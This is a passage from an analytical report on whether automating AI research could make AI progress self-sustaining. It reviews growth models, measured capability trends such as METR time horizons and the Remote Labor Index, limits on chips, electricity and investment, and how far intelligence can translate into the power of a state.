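For comparison, they roughly estimate the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

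Every part of this comparison is weak. The engineers judged their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think they very likely overestimated it. The survey also appeared with a different model, Mythos Preview. Research needs both engineers and computing power for experiments, so a fourfold gain for the engineers would mean a smaller gain for research as a whole. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the effect seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

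The 15% threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. This would roughly double the return to research and cut the threshold to about 7%, so the feedback would already be strong enough to make AI progress self-sustaining. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. Their conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is a reasonable guess, but changing one of their estimates could reverse it.

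Tadepalli (2026) uses a different model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and also finds the feedback close to the borderline. In Jones's model, enough first-year students could replace any brilliant researcher, because only total research effort counts. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them with a given amount of computing power.

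AI's capability and efficiency both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become a bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both returns must be above 1 for progress to accelerate by itself. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli varied the uncertain inputs in 200,000 simulations, both returns were above 1 in 49% of them.

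Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could be a serious bottleneck. In the model, AI also never takes over all the tasks, and AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task is treated only as a gain in efficiency. How fast efficiency improves is by far the largest uncertainty, and published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

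Better data might not settle the matter either. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can prove whether an explosion will happen, since returns may change later. Near the borderline, small measurement errors lead to completely different forecasts.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

AI research might also accelerate without making AI much more powerful. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so AI could rapidly get better at programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check, while improving slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term.

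This would be one route to a practical stop, but the stop might not last. A narrow system might discover, say, a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with everything else.

An acceleration may also be just a *growth spurt*. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which takes half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Some improvements are also limited in how far they can go. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

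### Chips and the wider economy

Besides improving software, AI could help design better chips or build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50% that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The figure is about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. These are Forethought's own judgements, and all three assume that AI has already automated AI research.

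*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how these loops can reinforce one another. Progress in one field of research makes others more productive, and AI raises economic output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as AI took over further tasks fast enough.

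The six-year figure is best read as a sign of strong acceleration, not as a date. Ord's argument about generation time also applies here, especially to hardware, because building a chip factory takes much longer than writing a program. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calculation partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad objects to the assumption that fast growth will continue. People who predict a singularity usually imagine AI several orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. To reach that level, its intelligence would have to keep growing exponentially or faster for a long time. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and thinks they need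 correspondingly strong evidence.

Many things grow quickly for a while and then slow down. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing hyperbolically. Growth has since slowed, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at about 11 billion.

Thorstad also expects AI research to get harder, as research in other fields has. For example, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad adds that computers' intelligence has grown much more slowly than their hardware has improved. If so, each further gain in intelligence requires a larger improvement in hardware than the last.

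The models address part of this objection. In Jones's equation, ideas already get harder to find, but growth can still accelerate if each improvement adds enough new researchers. AI could add them quickly. Genewein and colleagues point out that if effective compute continues to grow tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. The chip industry took four decades to increase its research effort that much. However, the additional researchers would still have to wait for experiments, and drug development suggests that such waits can matter a great deal.

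Ord replies to the problem of sustained growth that a model can be useful without being right forever. If AI improved by many orders of magnitude before levelling off, a hyperbola might describe most of the rise well, though not the end. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an essay responding to the philosophical critics, concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly produce changes that matter for safety within a short time.

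Thorstad is right that nobody has shown explosive growth would last long enough to produce a machine thousands of times more intelligent than a person. But AI might exceed the power of a state without such a machine, since many copies of a less intelligent system could be enough.

### Is there a stopping point at the level of a state?

No variable in these equations represents a nation state. The logistic equation allows a ceiling at any level, and no one discussed here, including Ord, gives a reason to put it near the power of one country. A minimum generation time limits the speed of growth however powerful AI has become.

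Diminishing returns could still keep AI near the level of a state for a long time. Suppose an AI workforce starts at a thousandth of the size of China's research workforce and grows in proportion to A, at the initial pace used in the table. Going from the size of China's workforce to the size of the world's would take about four and a half months with r = 1.2, 20 months with r = 1, and 72 years with r = 0.5. For most purposes, 72 years would be a plateau. But growth would also have been slow for decades before AI reached the size of China's workforce, so the slow growth would not be specific to the level of a state.

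A human bottleneck could produce a ceiling, and Tadepalli's model gives a formula for its height. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited computing power the research effort cannot exceed that of the human staff multiplied by 1/(1 − α)^2.56. The exponent comes from Tadepalli's central estimate of how well one task can substitute for another. If the formula held for research in general, which is a bigger step than Tadepalli takes, a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers could match China's 3.3 million researchers once AI could do about 95.8% of the tasks, and the world's 10.7 million at about 97.3%. The laboratory's research effort would stop between those two levels only if automation stalled within that range of about one and a half percentage points.

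The models are more informative about whether one developer would pull away from the others. If two laboratories follow the same curve six months apart, the leader's A is always about 1.4 times the follower's when r is 1. After six years, the ratio shrinks to 1.1 if r is 0.5 and grows to about 14 if r is 1.2. Whether r is above or below 1 could therefore determine whether rivals stay close enough to hold a leader in check, even if AI never stops improving. This calculation leaves out technological diffusion, which would make the gap grow more slowly or even close it.

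## Measured trends in AI capability and its inputs

The growth models depend on quantities that researchers can partly measure. Chips and money leave records, so the growth of AI's inputs is fairly well known. Capability is harder to measure because it has no agreed unit.

### Chips, money and software

Genewein and colleagues multiply three factors to estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. The computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade, and algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10.

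Hardware and investment together give growth of 3.75-fold a year, and other measurements are similar. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year.

The software factor is much less certain. Researchers usually cannot observe it directly, so they work out how much of AI's improvement comes from extra computing power and attribute the rest to software. The table combines five estimates with the figure of 3.75.

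| Software improvement per year | What the estimate covers | Growth of effective compute per year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Small models, first stage of training | 5.6× | 4.0 years |
| 2.5× | Largest models, first stage of training | 9.4× | 3.1 years |
| 3× | The figure Genewein and colleagues use | 11.25× | 2.9 years |
| 6× | Modern models, across many tests | 22.5× | 2.2 years |
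| 10× | Modern models, whole training process | 37.5× | 1.9 years |

The highest software estimate is almost seven times the lowest, but using the lowest only doubles the time to a thousandfold increase. The pace of software improvement also affects how soon it could reach its limits. The corrected version of Forethought's estimate leaves room for about 10 more orders of magnitude of software improvement, which would take 21 years at threefold a year and 10 years at tenfold.

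### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR records how long people take to do each task, then runs each model about eight times on every task. It fits a logistic curve to the results to predict a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to one half.

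According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an analysis by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, GPT-2 could do tasks that take people a few seconds, and GPT-4 could do tasks that take a few minutes. By September 2026, the best models could do tasks that take people more than 16 hours. This task length, called the time horizon, doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since, so its growth has risen from about 3.3-fold to eightfold a year.

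The models are much weaker if they have to be reliable. At 80% reliability, the time horizon in September 2026 was only about three hours. A logistic curve through the 50% and 80% horizons would put the 99% horizon at roughly four minutes. That is a long extrapolation, but it helps explain why models that can do two days' work still cannot replace most employees.

METR has struggled to find tasks that are long enough. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially,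 but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at programming.

Two reanalyses suggest that METR's trend is more trustworthy than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

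Performance inside companies also looks much worse than METR's trend implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths estimated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If AI improved as fast at real work as at METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, so AI may be improving more slowly at real work.

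### Combined scores and paid projects

A single test of AI is useful only for a while, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many tests. Epoch AI treats a model's expected score on a test as depending on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, then estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best explain the actual scores. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

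Progress on this kind of index has recently sped up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found the speed-up on Anthropic's own version of the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's broader estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz adds that the results for public models alone could also fit a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on models that Anthropic had not released.

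*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on projects that freelancers have already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the agents' work with the freelancers'. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's version to be at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% on the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%. The top score therefore rose sixteenfold in thirteen months. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so this rate of growth cannot last another year, and the index will level off even if AI keeps improving.

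### How much AI research AI now does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate work like their own.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead.

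Counts of code have a similar weakness. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that its engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But engineers also have to decide what to build and coordinate with colleagues, as 80,000 Hours points out, and writing code faster does not speed up those tasks.

Controlled trials are better evidence, but they are hard to keep up to date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker and colleagues at METR, reports the best-known one. In it, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many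 programmers didn't want to work without AI, which biased the results. The original finding is about tools that are now nearly two years old.

Survey evidence on AI's effects needs careful interpretation. In a May 2026 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

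According to Anthropic figures reported by Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers in 64% of AI research decisions in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests that AI is getting better at choosing what to try as well as at writing code, at least in the kinds of decision Anthropic tested.

The broadest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had unusually deep access to the company's data and could interview its researchers. They concluded that AI's own contribution probably caused most of the recent acceleration, but according to EconoTimes they cited no decisive evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders must therefore take much of the conclusion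 on trust. Even if the pace doubled while staff and chips were also growing, that alone would not make progress self-sustaining.

### Whether scarce computing power would hold research back

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and that experiments took most of the rest. Millions of AI researchers might therefore achieve little if they had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

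Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how the companies' use of each responded to changes in relative cost. If researchers can make up for scarce computing power, a company should shift strongly towards whichever is cheaper.

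How easily researchers could replace computing power depended on what the study counted as an experiment. In its simpler model, they could do so quite easily. In its other model, useful experiments had to grow along with the largest AI models, and extra researchers were of little use without more chips. The data were not enough to show which model was right.

In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested important past software innovations on small models and found that these explained only a small part of the efficiency gains that earlier studies had reported. Much of the rest came from innovations that help more as models grow, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If future innovations are similar, a laboratory would need more chips to make full use of better software.

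Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Let A be the quality of the software, T the computing power used for training and C the resulting capability:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does not increase C until T grows too. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would then stop making technical progress, however many AI researchers it had.

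The recent acceleration in AI progress counts against the strongest versions of the view that computing power constrains it. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, computing power cannot be as tight a constraint as some economists have suggested. Davidson still thinks computing power could become a tight constraint later, and considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

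### Limits on the inputs

Growth in the chip supply is likely to slow first. 80,000 Hours says that production of AI chips has grown quickly partly by using factory capacity that used to make mobile phone chips. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories, which need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

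In a pessimistic case, chip production would grow only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would grow about 1.5-fold a year. A tenfold increase would take 5.7 years, compared with 1.7 years at the recent rate of 3.75-fold a year.

Electricity could become scarce at about the same time. 80,000 Hours expects AI chips to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40% or more. AI companies could afford to pay two or three times the usual price for power, but new power stations take years to build. Data centres also face local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

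Investment that grows 2.5-fold a year rises a hundredfold in five years. Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres that could train a model with a hundred times the computing power of GPT-4. According to 80,000 Hours, another hundredfold increase would cost trillions. Revenue would have to pay for it. The leading AI companies were earning about $100 billion a year in autumn 2026. Their revenue has more than tripled each year since 2022, and at that rate it would be close to $10 trillion after four more years. If customers stopped finding new uses for AI, the money for further growth would run out much earlier. In *The End of AI Exponentiation*, Kebande (2026) warns that investors may already be valuing AI companies for abilities their systems will never have.

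Kebande also argues that developers are running out of high-quality human writing, and that training on AI's own output may make models worse. Developers have partly solved this in mathematics and programming by letting a model attempt many problems, using a program to find the correct solutions, and training the next model on those. This method is much harder to use where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

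The number of human researchers cannot keep multiplying either. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in computing power and in the research workforce both slowed sharply, progress that used to take two years would take five to seven. It expects this slowdown between 2028 and 2032, unless AI can take over enough of the research or generate enough revenue to prevent it.

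These shortages would slow AI progress but would not set a maximum for AI's capability. Their timing depends on factories, power stations and investors, so AI might be far weaker than a state when they arrive, or already stronger.

### Work that is hard to grade

AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, which a computer usually can't check. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task.

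Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Their best task was analysing a data centre, on which two Claude models did as well as a contractor.

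The contrast with the Remote Labor Index probably comes from the type of work. A freelance client usually describes what the finished product should be, but a researcher often has to work out which question is worth answering. METR's newest tests fit this explanation. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

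Such work could become harder to grade as AI improves. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of AI agents to make progress in several areas of science and mathematics, without giving them any starting ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced so many results that Gusev and Bernal Neira expected a full review to take months. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. If people cannot tell which of an AI's results are good, they cannot reward the good ones in training.

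80,000 Hours suggests that AI could do the grading, because recognising a good strategy is easier than inventing one. This may well work in some fields, but models still overrate their own output and score arguments worse than people do, so training on their judgements could reinforce their mistakes. Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem in mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for diplomacy or military strategy.

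### Earlier predictions of a plateau

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this with some consistency within months, and GPT-4 answered it easily.

In 2024 many people thought that ever-larger training runs were bringing smaller gains, and they were partly right. But developers were already starting to train models to reason, an approach GPT-5 later relied on. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing on a set of difficult science questions. By October 2024 OpenAI's o1, the first of the new reasoning models, scored 70% on them, about as well as people with PhDs in the relevant fields.

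The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people. Greenblatt (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025) had thought that time horizons might reach eight hours by then, but found only moderately faster progress than before and no very large jumps. A year later, time horizons were above 16 hours. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that useful AI agents were about a decade away. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

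Even people who expected fast progress have underestimated it. The 80,000 Hours article forecast in August 2025 that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models had solved nearly all of it by September 2026.

This record is a good reason to distrust arguments that AI has reached its limit because current models fail at some task. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that such a failure is evidence about one model on one date. Kebande's recent argument for a slowdown has this weakness, because the newest model named in its chart of growth in training compute is Claude 3.5, from 2024.

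But this progress may not continue. Each time one way of improving AI weakened, developers found another, and they may not always be able to. Training in reasoning could expand very quickly at first because it used a tiny share of computing power. It now uses most of the computing power devoted to training, so it can grow only as fast as that total. The coming limits on chips and electricity are also better documented than most earlier reasons for expecting a plateau.

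### From benchmarks to the power of a state

None of the broad measures of AI capability had levelled off by November 2026, so a general plateau has probably not begun. As the logistic equation shows, steady growth does not reveal where a ceiling lies, and each measure also has its own distortions. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a proper scale. One more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature, but one more point on a test may reflect a small or an enormous improvement in AI. A test can therefore show that one model is better than another but not by how much, and a bend in a curve of test scores may come from the test rather than from a change in the pace of AI progress.

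These tests also don't measure the power of a state. METR measures how long a task takes a human expert, while a national research effort consists of millions of people doing different things at once. There is no reason to expect METR's trend to continue smoothly from one to the other, so a date projected by extending it that far means very little. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, that date would be 2036, when it would equal a year's work by all of China's researchers, about 6.6 billion hours.

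The tests also leave out most of what separates capability from power. In METR's tasks and the Remote Labor Index, an AI receives its tools and instructions, and nobody tries to stop it. A state has to obtain its own resources and act against rivals who resist, and even perfect scores on these tests would not show whether an AI could do that.

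## Studies of science and industry on turning intelligence into power

Even an AI with perfect test scores might gain little power if it faced a delay or a ceiling. A delay postpones the gain, as when a new aircraft design has to wait three years for a factory, while a ceiling limits how large the gain can ever be, as when a river carries only enough water for one dam. The two can look the same for years, but only a ceiling could keep AI at the level of a state permanently.

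### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines an AI that can order materials and direct laboratory experiments but has no body. To judge what it could achieve, he asks, as economists do, how much one more unit of an input adds. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. Amodei uses this example, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), to suggest that other inputs become the limit when intelligence is abundant.

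*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists the five limits he names. Experiments take time, because cells grow and metals corrode at their own pace. Some problems need data that nobody has collected yet. Some systems, such as the weather, are too complex to predict far ahead. People may refuse to cooperate, or the law may require their consent. The laws of physics make some things impossible.

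Slow experiments and missing data mostly cause delays, while complexity and physical law can set ceilings. Human constraints can do either, depending on how long people maintain them. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of the obstacles over time. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision* quotes his prediction that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

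### The case of a new medicine

A new drug normally goes through three stages of testing in people. Researchers first check its safety in a few dozen volunteers, which takes several months. They then look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients, which can take two years. In the last stage they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually for one to four years.

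If finding a drug and testing it in the laboratory took four years and the human trials took six, an AI that did the first part in a day would cut the total from ten years to six. Each drug would arrive only about 1.7 times as fast. In a real case, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved at most two days.

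Eleven months was still far less than usual, because governments paid for factories in advance and so many people were catching the virus that the trials produced results quickly. The length of a trial therefore depends on money and rules as well as biology.

Human trials delay each drug without limiting how many drugs researchers can test at once. If AI found a thousand promising drugs, companies could start testing them all at the same time, and the medicines would begin to arrive six years later. AI could also choose better candidates. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If only half did, the same trials would produce five times as many medicines. The number of patients and doctors would eventually limit output, but at a level far above today's.

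### Physical inputs as a ceiling

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, put the idea of a ceiling into an equation. They divide the economy into physical work, which changes things in the world, and intelligence work, which people or computers can do remotely. In a car factory, for example, better control software can raise output and reduce waste, but the machines still have a top speed. Their equation is:

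Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, P is physical work and I is intelligence work. The weight τ reflects how important physical work is, and ρ determines how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually express this ease as an *elasticity of substitution*, equal to 1/(1 − ρ). If it is below 1, both kinds of work are necessary, and output has a ceiling when only one grows.

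The table shows how output changes when intelligence grows and physical work stays the same. Both kinds of work start at 1 and have equal weight.

| Growth in intelligence | Output if elasticity is 0.6 | Output if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1× | 4.3× |
| 100-fold | 2.6× | 30× |
| 1,000-fold | 2.8× | 266× |
| Unlimited | 2.8× | Unlimited |

Kording and Marinescu use 0.6 as their main estimate of how far intelligence can replace physical work. Nobody has measured this, so they take the figure from research on how far machines can replace workers in American factories. The equal weights on intelligence and physical work are only an illustration. If physical work had a weight of 30% instead, unlimited intelligence would raise output about sixfold.

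This is the closest any of the models comes to AI stopping at about the power of a state, because a country's land, factories and workers would limit what its AI could do. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it alone had unlimited intelligence and every country's physical inputs stayed the same, a 2.8-fold increase in its output would bring it almost level with all other countries combined. A sixfold increase would give it about twice their output.

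Some evidence suggests that intelligence has limited returns. Kording and Marinescu point out that information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even in the 1990s and 2000s, when computers were doubling in speed every two years. In American surveys from late 2024, AI saved workers an average of 1.4% of their time, but they were using chatbots far weaker than today's agents. Among people, very high intelligence doesn't guarantee great achievement. Two children who were rejected from a study of gifted children because their IQs were too low later won Nobel Prizes. But human intelligence varies within a narrow range, so the evidence from people is weak evidence about machines far outside that range.

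### Organisations and control of the environment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people and organisations determine how quickly a technology changes the world. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They accept that AI may transform society, but object to treating it as a separate species that acts largely on its own.

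Electricity took decades to make factories much more productive. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors. That was about forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they see as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago but are far more powerful because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. An AI that controlled none of these would have little power however intelligent it was, and people could choose to keep it that way.

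This comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Human minds invented those tools and institutions, so an AI that could do thousands of years of inventing in a short time might gain a similar advantage over people, depending on whether anyone let it build its inventions.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but still think that human and organisational change will do more than capability to set the pace of that transformation. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They agree that clinical trials are a bottleneck in medicine, but ask whether people could shorten the delay by using computer simulations or changing regulations.

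Competition may push people to adopt new technologies sooner. Genewein and colleagues point to a long-standing argument that countries and companies that adopt powerful technologies tend to expand, while those that resist tend to lose influence or disappear. A hospital can keep its old procedures for another ten years more easily than an army whose rival has changed.

### New concepts and the need for experiments

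AI may also be unable to make some discoveries. If Lerchner's abstraction barrier is real, AI might exhaust what existing science makes possible and then stall. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained only on science from before Newton. It would have no concept of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism, so it would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

But the smartest people of 1650 could not have done so either. Einstein needed more than two centuries of further observations, including measurements of Mercury's orbit and the speed of light, to develop and test his theory. The thought experiment may show a need for new observations more than a weakness in the machine. Lerchner goes further and argues that computation alone can never discover basic new concepts, because only an experiencing being can connect symbols with physical reality, but no experiment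 has settled this.

Genewein and colleagues call the need to test ideas against reality the *embodied bottleneck*. If AI needed such tests to become more intelligent, it could improve only as fast as experimental science. This would slow it down greatly, but it would still learn something from each experiment.

For now, AI agents also struggle with research that nobody has divided into clear tasks. Kapoor and colleagues report that when they first tested leading agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

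### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If the twentieth century had moved that fast, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

Their argument starts with the growth of research effort, which is about 4% a year for people. AI companies could run about 25 times as many AI systems each year as the year before, because the same computing power could run ten times as many and the amount of computing power was growing 2.5-fold. Once AI did as much research as people, total research effort would therefore grow hundreds of times faster than it does now.

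Progress that is ten times as fast needs much more than ten times the effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double each year. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not accelerate its own development, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. That is a ten-millionfold increase in ten years, enough for more than three hundred years of progress at today's pace. (One passage gives the increase as ten billion, which doesn't match their own table.)

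To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they round the required increase up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. The increase in their conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger than that.

A tenfold increase would not be enough if research needed experiments as well as thought. In Kording and Marinescu's equation, unlimited intelligence without more laboratories could raise research output only 2.8-fold, or about sixfold if physical work had a weight of 30%. A 600-fold increase in output would then require laboratories to grow 100- to 200-fold in ten years, doubling every 1.3 to 1.5 years. This is only a rough check, since the equation describes a whole economy.

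MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the slowest field does not hold back all the others. Mathematics, computer science and the parts of biology that rely on simulation could advance enormously even if drug trials took as long as ever. AI could also learn more from each experiment by spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on planning it and analysing the results. Both points are plausible, but average progress across fields is a poor guide to power. States depend heavily on energy, industry and weapons, and improving these requires building and testing things.

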